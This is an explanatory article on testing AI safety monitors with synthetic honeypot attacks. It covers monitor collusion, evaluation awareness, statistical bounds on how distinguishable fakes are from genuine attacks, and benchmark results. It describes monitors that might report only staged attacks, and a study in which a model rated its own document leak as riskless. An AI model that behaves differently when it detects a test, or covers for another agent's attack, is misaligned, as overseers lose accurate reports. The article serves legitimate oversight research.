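# Making synthetic honeypot attacks indistinguishable from genuine AI agent attacks

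## What is a synthetic attack meant to prove about an AI monitor?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. It can read files, write and run code, and send messages. Developers run far more agents than their staff could supervise, so they have a second model, the monitor, do much of that work. The monitor reads the transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and flags what looks harmful for people to investigate.

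A synthetic attack is a test for such a monitor. Testers fabricate a transcript in which the agent appears to do harm, for instance by planting a security flaw in a company's code, and mix it in with the transcripts the monitor usually reads. Synthetic attacks are also called honeypots, after the computer security term for a decoy that lures intruders. The monitor's catch rate is the share of these attacks that it reports. The developer ultimately wants to know the catch rate on genuine attacks, meaning harm that an agent attempts of its own accord in real use.

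The two rates could differ because of which model does the monitoring. A weak monitor may fail to follow what a strong agent is doing, so developers would like one at least as capable as the agent. The most capable model available is often the agent's own model or a closely related one. If developers can't rule out that the agent has harmful aims, they can't rule it out for that monitor either. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a concern from earlier work that a monitor might decline to report an action when it infers that a copy of itself took the action and that nobody is running an evaluation. Researchers call this collusion. It is a hypothesis about powerful systems, and the tests are partly meant to find out whether a given monitor colludes.

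### Why the developer cannot wait for genuine attacks

Measuring a monitor's catch rate on genuine attacks directly requires a set of known attacks, which is hard to collect if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one transcript in 100,000 contains a genuine attack. A developer who wanted a hundred attacks would have to search about ten million transcripts, and because transcripts arrive without labels, experts would have to spend time identifying the attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the AI developer Anthropic's report of the same name, describes a pipeline in which monitors read agents' work, a further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week. At the assumed rate, a random sample of the same size, about 2,600 transcripts a year, would include a genuine attack about once every 38 years.

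Reviewers also don't see a random sample of transcripts, because the pipeline shows them only those the monitor flagged. Their reviews therefore give a fair idea of how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but almost no idea of how often it misses an attack.

A developer who measures the monitor's catch rate on genuine attacks also risks real damage, because any attack the monitor misses could succeed.

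A deployment record with no major incidents is a poor substitute for synthetic attacks when measuring a monitor's catch rate. It could mean that no agent attacked, that the monitor caught every attempt, or that it let through a few small ones whose effects nobody has traced. The record is more useful as evidence about catastrophes, since people tend to notice them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used it this way when reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public deployment that had passed with no major incident.

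### The inference from test to real use

So developers make their own attacks. Written out, the scheme has four steps:

1. Testers make a set of synthetic attacks.
2. They mix these into the monitor's ordinary work.
3. They measure the catch rate on the synthetic attacks.
4. They infer that the monitor's catch rate on genuine attacks is about the same.

Testers mix synthetic attacks with harmless transcripts so that they can count false alarms, because a monitor that reported every transcript would catch every attack and still be useless. Mixing also avoids a separate test session, which would itself be a hint that the attacks in it are staged.

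Unlike the other steps, which are practical work, the fourth is an argument, and it holds only if the monitor treats synthetic and genuine attacks alike. Language model testing in general relies on the same assumption. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) states it as the premise that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment, and points out that this can fail once a model infers that it is being evaluated and adjusts its responses. Anthropic says of its own audits that how much an alarming transcript should change one's view of deployment risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one.

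Both conditions carry over to monitors. If testers write clumsy attacks and agents attempt subtle ones, even an honest monitor will do worse in real use than in the test. This is the familiar problem of a school exam that is easier than the job. A monitor that behaves differently because it has recognised the test is a less familiar problem, and a numerical example makes it easier to understand.

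### Two monitors with the same score

Take two monitors and give each of them 100 synthetic attacks. Each reports 95.

One monitor is honest and reports all the harm it notices, but it overlooks some. The other notices all the harm but reports only what looks fabricated. It reports 95 of the 100 synthetic attacks and lets the other five through because they look real enough. Now suppose that genuine attacks are as hard to spot as the synthetic ones, and that five in a hundred of them look fabricated.

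| | Honest monitor | Colluding monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks reported, of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Why it passes the other five | It overlooks the harm | It takes them for genuine |
| Genuine attacks reported, of 100 | About 95 | About 5 |

A score of 95 out of 100 can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because it is equally likely under both. A developer who began with a 10% suspicion that the monitor colludes should still have a 10% suspicion after seeing the score. The score also has sampling error, since 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%. More tests of the same quality would narrow that range, but they wouldn't change the gap between the columns.

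The five misses may not help the developer tell the honest monitor from the colluding one. The honest monitor should miss the attacks that are hardest to see, and the colluding one should miss those that look most real. But a subtle attack embedded in plausible work is both hard to see and realistic, so the two monitors may well miss the same transcripts.

A monitor that lets blatant synthetic attacks through has plainly failed, whatever the reason, but a high score is evidence of a good monitor only if the assumption in the fourth step holds. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* similarly argues that testing agents with fabricated situations could well expose a scheming model but could hardly show that a model isn't scheming. The essay exempts tests of monitors from many of its objections, in part because testers can run them throughout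 deployment, on material from real work.

### Failing to notice and choosing not to report

The two monitors miss attacks for different reasons. The developer observes only a monitor's catch rate, which is the chance that it notices the harm multiplied by the chance that it reports harm it has noticed. The honest monitor notices the harm in 95% of attacks and always reports it. The colluding monitor notices the harm in every attack, but reports it in 95% of synthetic attacks and only 5% of genuine ones. Both monitors therefore catch 95% of synthetic attacks, and the developer can't tell them apart by that rate.

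If a monitor rarely notices harm, the problem is incompetence, and better instructions or a more capable model should help. A monitor that notices harm but rarely reports it is colluding. A more capable model may make collusion worse, because it will probably be better at telling which attacks are staged. Anthropic treats collusion as a separate question in a risk report, where "Limited opportunity for collusion" has its own heading next to others on sabotage capability and hidden reasoning.

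The line is harder to draw in practice than the arithmetic suggests. The best evidence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who tested how ten models judged actions presented either in a fresh conversation, as a user's submission, or in the model's own earlier turn, as something it had just done. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software issues and then rated whether the patches were correct, while the software's test suite determined which ones were. The experiment measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor under test scored 0.99 on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere, 0.92 on its own patches when it rated them in the next turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same response.

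In some extreme cases from a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the conversation history showed the same leak as its own action. The models were very unlikely to be scheming, although from outside this looks just like a monitor covering for itself. Most of the effect came from the layout of the conversation, and telling a model outright that it had written the code barely changed its ratings.

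This is a problem for the four-step inference. A developer who had tested these monitors on ready-made examples would have overrated them, even though no dishonesty was involved. Khullar and colleagues conclude that ruling out intentional scheming does not rule out failures that resemble collusion, and that finding such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming. The numbers may not carry over to a separate monitor, because the datasets were simple and a monitor that reads another agent's transcript in a fresh context is close to the condition in which the models did well. The study shows that the last step can fail without any dishonesty, but not how often it fails for monitors of this kind.

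### Recognising a test and acting on it

Collusion like that in the example requires a monitor that can recognise a test and is willing to behave differently when it does. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and it is harmless by itself. An honest monitor might recognise every synthetic attack as synthetic and still report it, because reporting attacks is its job.

A little algebra shows how the two combine. Consider a monitor that notices every attack and whose reports depend only on whether it takes the attack for a test. Let *s* be the chance that it takes a synthetic attack for a test, and *g* the chance that it takes a genuine attack for one. Let *a* be its reporting rate when it believes it is in a test, and *b* its reporting rate when it believes the attack is genuine. Its catch rate is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* on synthetic attacks and *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*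 on genuine ones. Subtract, and the error in the fourth step comes out as

(*s* − *g*) × (*a* − *b*).

The left bracket is ability and the right one is willingness. If either is zero, the inference holds. For the colluding monitor above, they are 0.9 and 1, which produces the fall from 95 to 5. Nobody can observe *b* directly without genuine attacks, so researchers try to shrink the left bracket by making the two kinds of attack hard to tell apart.

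If a monitor's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the monitor hasn't noticed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising an evaluation, putting that recognition into words, and acting on it. Heidari and colleagues measured the first two in six open-weight models. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations distinguished test prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, which is a moderate signal. Yet a judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Across prompts, the internal signal was nearly unrelated to whether the model expressed awareness in its output.

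The findings on willingness conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which such edits had small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. This work concerns models in general, and a monitor's willingness may differ. Some evaluators already act on this doubt. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside group declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often mentioned that it was in a test.

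### Editing a fake attack into real work

In an online forum exchange, AI safety researchers discussed how to build tests that a model cannot recognise. To tempt an agent, testers have to stage an opportunity for harm, with a believable task and surroundings, and the agent may notice that any part of it is fake. One participant pointed out that testers can avoid this problem when testing a monitor by editing a fake attack into a transcript of real work, in the hope that the monitor cannot distinguish the result from a real attack. The other participant agreed that this was relatively promising. If the fakes were indistinguishable, and there were enough tests, a monitor that came across an attack would have to assume it was probably a fake.

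Such a transcript is attractive because most of it comes from real use. The testers keep the user's request, the files and the agent's earlier steps, and write only the harmful action and whatever must change after it to stay consistent. *When can we trust untrusted monitoring* (Gardner-Challis, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In that sketch, a developer would have to bound four quantities, one of which is the monitor's ability to tell genuine attacks from honeypots.

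The edit can still be detectable. Redwood Research warns that it might be really hard to be sure that fabricated material has no "tells", because models have read enormous amounts of text and know patterns in it that people are unaware of. A synthetic attack could have three kinds of tells. First, the testers, or the model they used, may write the harmful step in wording or code that differs from the agent's own. Second, the set of tests as a whole may favour tasks and misdeeds that agents seldom attempt in real use, even if each test could pass as genuine on its own. Third, the agent's genuine attacks might contain a feature that testers don't know about and so fail to reproduce.

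## What would "indistinguishable" mean, and how could it be measured?

A tell is any feature that appears more or less often in synthetic attacks than in genuine ones. Testers can't list every possible tell in advance, but the total variation distance between the two kinds of attack accounts for all of them, because it is the largest difference in frequency that any feature could show. A monitor's catch rate can therefore fall by no more than this distance between the test and real use.

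### The largest gap that any feature can produce

Let *P* be the distribution of genuine attacks and *Q* the distribution of synthetic ones. Both cover exactly what the monitor reads, which is the transcript plus anything from the monitor's harness (the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and notices). If testers record which attacks are synthetic in a log that the monitor cannot open, the log does not affect *P* or *Q*.

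Suppose that 30% of synthetic attacks and 5% of genuine attacks contain a code comment that explains the harmful line. The gap for this feature is 0.25. The total variation distance (TV) between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap for any feature, where a feature can be any combination of details, however complicated. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if some feature appears in every synthetic attack and in no genuine attack.

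TV also determines how accurately the best possible judge can tell synthetic attacks from genuine ones. Suppose a coin toss decides which kind the judge sees. The judge's best strategy is to choose the distribution that makes the transcript more likely. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the error rate of this strategy as (1 − TV)/2. The best possible judge is therefore right 55% of the time when TV is 0.1, barely better than chance, and 95% of the time when TV is 0.9.

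It is a short step from here to catch rates. Whether the monitor reports a transcript is itself a feature of that transcript. The share of synthetic attacks with this feature is the catch rate on *Q*, and the share of genuine attacks with it is the catch rate on *P*. No feature produces a gap larger than TV, so

catch rate on *P* ≥ catch rate on *Q* − TV(*P*, *Q*).

If the monitor decides partly at random, averaging over its random choices gives the same result.

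Suppose a monitor catches 95% of synthetic attacks. A TV of 0.1 guarantees that it catches at least 85% of genuine ones, but a TV of 0.9 guarantees only 5%. The colluding monitor in the earlier example catches exactly 5%, because synthetic attacks looked fabricated 90 percentage points more often than genuine ones and the monitor exploited the full difference.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved the same inequality for detectors of AI-written text, with human and machine text in place of genuine and synthetic attacks. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses information theory to derive a related limit, which is that a model's actions cannot carry more information about whether the model is being tested than its input does.

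The bound holds for any monitor, honest or colluding, whatever its abilities. It also holds if genuine attacks are subtler than synthetic ones, because TV includes differences in subtlety.

The drawback of TV is that it counts every difference, whether or not it affects the monitor. If all the synthetic attacks are written in Python and half the genuine ones are in another language, TV is at least 0.5 and the guarantee drops to 45% or less, even though the monitor may work equally well on both languages. A small TV is therefore sufficient for trusting a test score, but not necessary.

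The bound also assumes that the monitor judges one attack at a time. Small differences add up when a judge sees many attacks that it knows are either all synthetic or all genuine. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which studies tests for tampering with deployed models, shows that the advantage from *N* independent samples is at most *N* times the TV for one. With a TV of 0.05, ten samples could give an advantage of up to 0.5. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, unless the two distributions are identical, the TV for the whole set of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Sadasivan and colleagues object that detectors seldom get many independent samples, because the sentences of a document depend on each other. How many a monitor gets depends on how testers deliver the attacks. A monitor that remembers past transcripts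 could learn more from a burst of synthetic attacks, all made in the same way, than from one attack among a thousand harmless transcripts.

### Limits on what a monitor can compute

The definition of TV allows any feature, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe to check. A real monitor can't exploit such a feature.

Language models are an example. They choose each word partly at random, usually with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking digits. With a 128-bit seed, a model can produce at most 2^128 different texts from a given prompt, which is far fewer than the number of possible texts of a few hundred words. Someone with unlimited computing power could list every text the model can produce and check whether a given text is on the list. A human would almost never write one of the listed texts,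 so the TV between human text and the model's text is nearly 1, even if the model writes exactly like a person.

Critics raised this point against Sadasivan and colleagues, whose results seemed weak if TV is always close to 1. The researchers replied by defining a computational version of TV, the largest gap produced by any feature that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays manageable as texts get longer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such program can distinguish a good pseudorandom generator from true randomness by more than a negligible margin. The computational TV is therefore almost the same as if the model had used true randomness.

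The bound on catch rates still holds with this change. A monitor's decision to report is a feature the monitor can compute, so its catch rate can't fall by more than the largest gap between *P* and *Q* on any such feature. Developers therefore only need *P* and *Q* to look alike to anything with the monitor's computing power.

This is a more realistic goal, but it has two weaknesses. First, polynomial time describes how a computation's running time grows and doesn't limit what a particular model can do. A more capable monitor can also check more features, so attacks that are indistinguishable to this year's monitor may not be to next year's. Second, cryptographers can argue that their generators are secure because they are based on mathematical problems that people have failed to solve for decades. No comparable argument exists for a fabricated attack that a tester or a model wrote by hand,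 so the only way to find out whether it is detectable is to try to detect it.

### Measuring the distance with pairs

Measuring TV directly would require knowing the probability of every possible transcript under both distributions, and there are far too many possible transcripts for that. Researchers can instead sort transcripts into a few bins and compare the shares of synthetic and genuine transcripts in each bin. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes this method for comparing evaluation tasks with deployment tasks. Its estimate is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares in each bin. If synthetic attacks fall into four task types in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and genuine attacks are split evenly among the four, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the estimate is 0.20.

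Sadasivan and colleagues applied the same method to text. They divided a model's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word or word fragment with the label of its group, and compared the resulting sequences. Larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, came closer to human text by this measure. But such an estimate is valid only for the chosen groups. For example, two sets of attacks can have the same mix of task types and still differ in every line of code.

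A more common approach is to measure how well a detector can tell synthetic transcripts from genuine ones. The detector scores each transcript for how fabricated it looks, and researchers summarise its performance by the AUROC, here the chance that a random synthetic transcript scores higher than a random genuine one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, applies this method to transcripts from evaluations and from deployment. A judge model reads each transcript several times, each time with a different question about whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment, and the benchmark combines the answers into a probability. The 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts make 137,529 possible pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs that the scores order correctly, with ties counting half.

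A judge can also make a two-alternative forced choice, in which it sees one real and one fabricated item and has to say which is fabricated. If it scores both items and picks the one with the higher score, its expected accuracy equals the AUROC of those scores.

The realism win rate instead counts the judge's mistakes, as the share of pairs in which a model ranks the constructed transcript as more realistic than the real one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) measured it by giving a model two full transcripts, one from a simulated audit and one from real use, and asking it to rank them by realism. The prompt came from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). In that earlier work, audits for one kind of cheating won 4.6% of pairs on average,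 and 32.8% once the auditor had real prompts and code to work with.

The win rate is thus about one minus the AUROC, so a win rate of 11% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89. The match is only approximate, because a judge that sees two transcripts side by side may notice a contrast it would miss when scoring them separately, or may favour whichever comes first. The choice of real transcripts also matters, because a judge could tell a coding audit from an ordinary chat without noticing anything fake about it. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use, and separately 20 sessions in which safety researchers worked with a coding agent.

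### What an AUROC implies for the guarantee

Sadasivan and colleagues showed that no detector can have an AUROC above

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph. Suppose the detector labels a transcript synthetic when its score exceeds some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of synthetic attacks that score above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine attacks that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it.

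Scoring above the cut-off is a feature like any other, so at every point on the curve the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most TV. The hit rate also can't exceed 1. The highest curve these limits allow starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and reaches 1 when the false-alarm rate is 1 − TV. The region above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV and area (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this area from 1 gives the formula. Sadasivan and colleagues also constructed distributions for which a detector reaches this limit, so no tighter formula holds in general.

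Solving for TV gives the form that is useful here:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

If a detector separates synthetic from genuine attacks with an AUROC of 0.89, TV is at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − 0.89)) ≈ 0.53. For a monitor that catches 95% of synthetic attacks, the guaranteed catch rate on genuine attacks is then at most 95% − 53% = 42%. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| AUROC of the detector | Approximate realism win rate | TV is at least | Guarantee from a 95% score is at most |
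|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.23 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.37 | 58% |
| 0.89 | 11% | 0.53 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.68 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.86 | 9% |

These figures don't predict how a monitor will perform. An honest monitor may well catch 95% of genuine attacks even if a detector reaches 0.99, but the developer can't conclude this from the test score alone. The developer would also need a separate reason to believe that the monitor doesn't act on the difference between synthetic and genuine attacks.

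The last column is also only a ceiling, because TV can be much larger than the AUROC suggests.

### Why an AUROC of 0.5 is not enough

Synthetic attacks can get an AUROC of 0.5 and a realism win rate of 50%, which looks like parity, even if half of them look more realistic than any genuine attack and the other half look less realistic than any. In that case, a judge that compares a random synthetic attack with a random genuine one will find the synthetic one more realistic exactly half the time.

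A monitor could still separate synthetic attacks from genuine ones without error by labeling as synthetic anything that looks either too realistic or not realistic enough. The total variation (TV) distance between the two groups is then 1, so a 95% score does not guarantee any degree of indistinguishability.

Statisticians know a milder version of this problem. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared how well several methods could distinguish samples from a normal distribution and from Student's *t*-distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both were shifted and scaled to have the same average and spread. As expected, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic is the AUROC on a different scale, did worst. It checks whether values from one sample tend to rank above values from the other, and here they don't. Methods sensitive to the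 distributions' shape, including a small neural network, did much better.

A win rate above 50% also means the synthetic attacks can be distinguished from real ones. If a model picked the synthetic attack as more realistic in 80% of pairs, a monitor could label the more realistic transcript in each pair as the fake and be right 80% of the time, the same accuracy as with a win rate of 20%.

The problem comes from scoring each transcript on a single scale of realism and then comparing only the rankings. A detector that learns which features matter doesn't have this limitation.

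### Training a detector

Lopez-Paz and Oquab studied such a procedure, the classifier two-sample test. Applied to attacks, it would go like this:

1. Take equal numbers of genuine and synthetic attacks and label them.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which it hasn't seen.

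If the two distributions are the same, there is nothing to learn and the accuracy should be close to 50%. The accuracy of guessing on *n* test items has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), so testers can calculate how surprising a given result would be if the distributions did not differ.

An accuracy above 50% also sets a minimum for TV. With equal numbers of each kind, TV is at least twice the accuracy minus one, so a true accuracy of 55% means a TV of at least 0.1. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, testers would need about 620 test items for an 80% chance of detecting that such a classifier does better than guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need training items, and more of them for a classifier that can find complicated patterns, but genuine attacks are too rare to supply that many.

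Accuracy ignores how confident a classifier is, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate how much more likely each item is under one distribution than under the other. The resulting test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test in classical theory.

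The classifier can also help testers improve their fakes. They can examine the synthetic attacks it identified most confidently, find what gave those attacks away, and correct it.

An experiment with generated images shows how much such a classifier can detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators of varying quality on photographs of bedrooms and faces, then ran two-sample tests on the raw pixels. The tests distinguished real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the images looked to people, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The researchers then passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs, which limited the tests to the kinds of feature that such a network detects. With this change, the results separated good generators from bad ones. Whether a fake is detectable therefore depends on which features the detector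 uses, and a monitor may use features that human reviewers don't.

A detector's failure to distinguish synthetic attacks from genuine ones doesn't show that every detector would fail. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that "accepting" the hypothesis that two distributions are the same means only failing to reject it. This is a serious problem for synthetic attacks because the guarantee requires an upper bound on TV. A successful detector gives only a lower bound, and no number of failed detectors can establish an upper bound.

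Testers can still make a failure more informative by using strong detectors. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that counting how often a model spontaneously mentions a test gives a lower bound on its awareness, while asking it to pick out the test probably gives something closer to an upper bound. A monitor busy with its ordinary work is unlikely to search harder for fakes than a model whose only task is to find them. But a colluding monitor might deliberately give wrong answers when asked to find the fake. Testers can avoid this risk by training their own classifier, which doesn't depend on the monitor's cooperation.

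### A worked example with meeting transcripts

*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study by the meeting-notes company Otter.ai, shows what a careful test of this kind involves, although it concerned office meetings rather than attacks. The researchers built a collection of 570 hours of synthetic meetings, with emails, slides and calendars. A Claude model from Anthropic wrote the first drafts. Such drafts are too orderly, because people take perfect turns, finish every topic and recap their action items at the end. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini compare each draft with an excerpt from a real meeting. If Gemini identified the draft as synthetic, a second Claude model revised it to remove the signs Gemini had cited, for up to five rounds.

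In an early version, one Claude model wrote, revised and judged the drafts. It typically rated a draft indistinguishable from a real meeting in the first round, even when the draft still had perfect handoffs and tidy recaps. Gemini consistently flagged drafts that Claude had accepted. If the researchers had relied on Claude alone, they would have wrongly concluded that the drafts could pass for real meetings.

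They then gave people a forced choice between one real and one synthetic excerpt, each 150 to 300 words long. The 24 annotators whose answers counted were professionals in meeting transcription, and each had passed two attention checks. As a control, some pairs used a cruder synthetic meeting that hadn't gone through the revision loop.

The annotators identified the cruder fakes in 43 of 54 trials (79.6%). With the revised meetings, they were right in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%). Without the cruder fakes as a control, a result near 50% could mean that the annotators weren't trying, or that excerpts of this length are too short to judge. Both explanations are unlikely because the same people did much better on the cruder fakes.

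Guessing would produce 189 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of just under 10. The annotators' 56.3% accuracy amounts to 24 more than that, and guessing would produce a result at least this far from 189, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time (*p* = 0.016). Porada and colleagues accordingly describe their meetings as still detectable. If the percentages are treated as AUROCs, TV is at least 0.07 for the revised meetings and 0.36 for the cruder ones.

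A smaller study might have missed this. Suppose the judge is right on exactly half of 150 pairs. The standard error is √(0.25/150), or about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 8 points either way, from 42% to 58%. That range includes a true accuracy of 56.3%. At 58%, TV would be at least 0.08, so a 95% score would guarantee no more than 87%. Shrinking the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 pairs. These calculations also assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the same 20 real transcripts are reused many times or if one sharp-eyed annotator supplies many of the answers.

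The excerpts were also short. A whole meeting in the collection averages around 2,900 words, so there is more text in which something could look wrong. Porada and colleagues therefore gave the model GPT-5.4 complete transcripts, one at a time, and asked whether each was real. It labelled nine of the 100 transcripts synthetic and was right about all nine, so it recognised 18% of the fakes without mistaking any real meeting for one. Because it labelled the other 91 real, including most of the fakes, it was right about only 59 of the 100 overall, which again looks close to guessing.

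Failing to copy some features of genuine attacks would harm a test of monitors more than including a few obvious fakes, even if TV were the same. Suppose that 18% of synthetic attacks are obvious fakes and that the rest follow exactly the same distribution as genuine attacks. To score 95%, a colluding monitor would have to report all the obvious fakes and 77 of every 82 other synthetic attacks. It can't tell those others from genuine attacks, so it would also report about 94% of genuine attacks, and the fakes would have done little harm to the test. Now suppose instead that 18% of genuine attacks have a feature that no synthetic attack has, and that the rest are indistinguishable from synthetic ones. The monitor could let all of those 18% through without lowering its score, and its catch rate on genuine attacks would fall to about 78%. TV is 0.18 in both cases.

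## How well do current models tell constructed transcripts from real ones?

Most published measurements cover how well models distinguish tests from real use in general. Researchers show a model an exam question, a staged safety scenario or a real coding session, and ask whether it comes from a test. A monitor would have the narrower task of distinguishing synthetic attacks from genuine ones, and a synthetic attack may share its user, its files and most of its steps with real work.

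The general studies are still useful because many of them have a model read somebody else's transcript, as a monitor does. They show which cues current models can detect in a written record, and some of these, such as the style of the model that wrote a step, can survive in an edited transcript. The scores are less applicable, because tests and real use often differ in topic and layout. Making a synthetic attack by editing real work removes most of these differences, so the scores probably overstate how easily a monitor would recognise a well-made one.

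### Asking models to classify transcripts

According to *EvalDetectBench*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources for *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They asked nine frontier models whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. The agent figure matters more for monitors, which mostly read agents' work. Agent transcripts may be easier to classify because a test of an agent needs invented files, tools and results, each of which can look unrealistic.

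Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and put them to all nine models. In *EvalDetectBench*, the researchers chose questions separately for each judge from a pool of 20. Most ask directly about the purpose of the exchange, and three ask about indirect signs, such as whether the conversation seems to have developed naturally. For each judge, the researchers set aside a fifth of the transcripts, tried every combination of up to five questions (21,699) and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

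With so many combinations, some will score well by luck, so the researchers also tested the chosen questions on transcripts not used to choose them. On those transcripts, the chosen questions usually matched or beat the fixed set, raising AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some judges. No question worked well for every judge. One about who benefits from the exchange was among the best for five of the six models examined, but GPT-5.4 did no better than chance with it.

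The benchmark's evaluation transcripts come from 29 sources, including programming tasks, hacking exercises and staged opportunities for misconduct. The deployment transcripts are mainly public chats and coding sessions that users had published. The table gives the results for the eight closed-source judges.

| Developer | Judge | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
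| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 |

Four open-weight judges scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Within each closed-source family, the newer models scored higher. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so the improvement in that family reflects model size as well as release date.

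The transcripts most like a synthetic attack come from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one model stages a situation and another responds to it. Of the benchmarks compared, Petri's transcripts were the hardest to recognise as tests. Averaged over the questions each judge model was asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled them tests 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 91% and GPT-5.4 62%.

These percentages overstate how well models tell the two apart, because models also mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment with two questions and only deployment transcripts, the judges answered "test" about half the time. A question that mentions evaluation may make any transcript look more like a test. The benchmark therefore reports AUROC, which doesn't change if the question raises every score equally. But the researchers could not rule out that the question raises scores mainly for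 ambiguous transcripts, which would change the AUROC.

### The model behind the real transcripts

Public collections of real use contain work by many models, and the researchers suspected that some models' work looks more like a test than others'. They also used the experiment with deployment transcripts to check this. Each of six models judged about 50 sessions by every model in the group, including itself. Every session came from real use, so which model had done the work should have made no difference.

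The model that produced a session clearly affected how often judges called it a test. The average share of "test" answers was 0.41 for sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Every judge, regardless of family, rated Claude's sessions most like real use. Judges hardly favoured their own family, with an average share of "test" answers of 0.50 for its sessions and 0.52 for the others.

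The researchers then split the variance in the scores by source. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25%, the judge for 27.08%, and particular pairings of writer and judge for 3.21%. These factors did not explain the remaining 58.47%.

This effect could arise because the models write differently or because their users ask for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and the reply. In one version they kept the original reply, and in the other each judge wrote its own. Without the original replies, the writer's share of the variance fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so most of the effect came from style. The requests from Claude's users looked the most test-like, but Claude's way of answering them outweighed that.

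The mix of models in a pool of real transcripts affects any measurement that compares tests with that pool. If the pool contains many Gemini transcripts, real use looks more like a test, and every judge seems worse at telling them apart. Testers therefore have a reason to care which model writes a synthetic attack, apart from whether a monitor can recognise its own writing.

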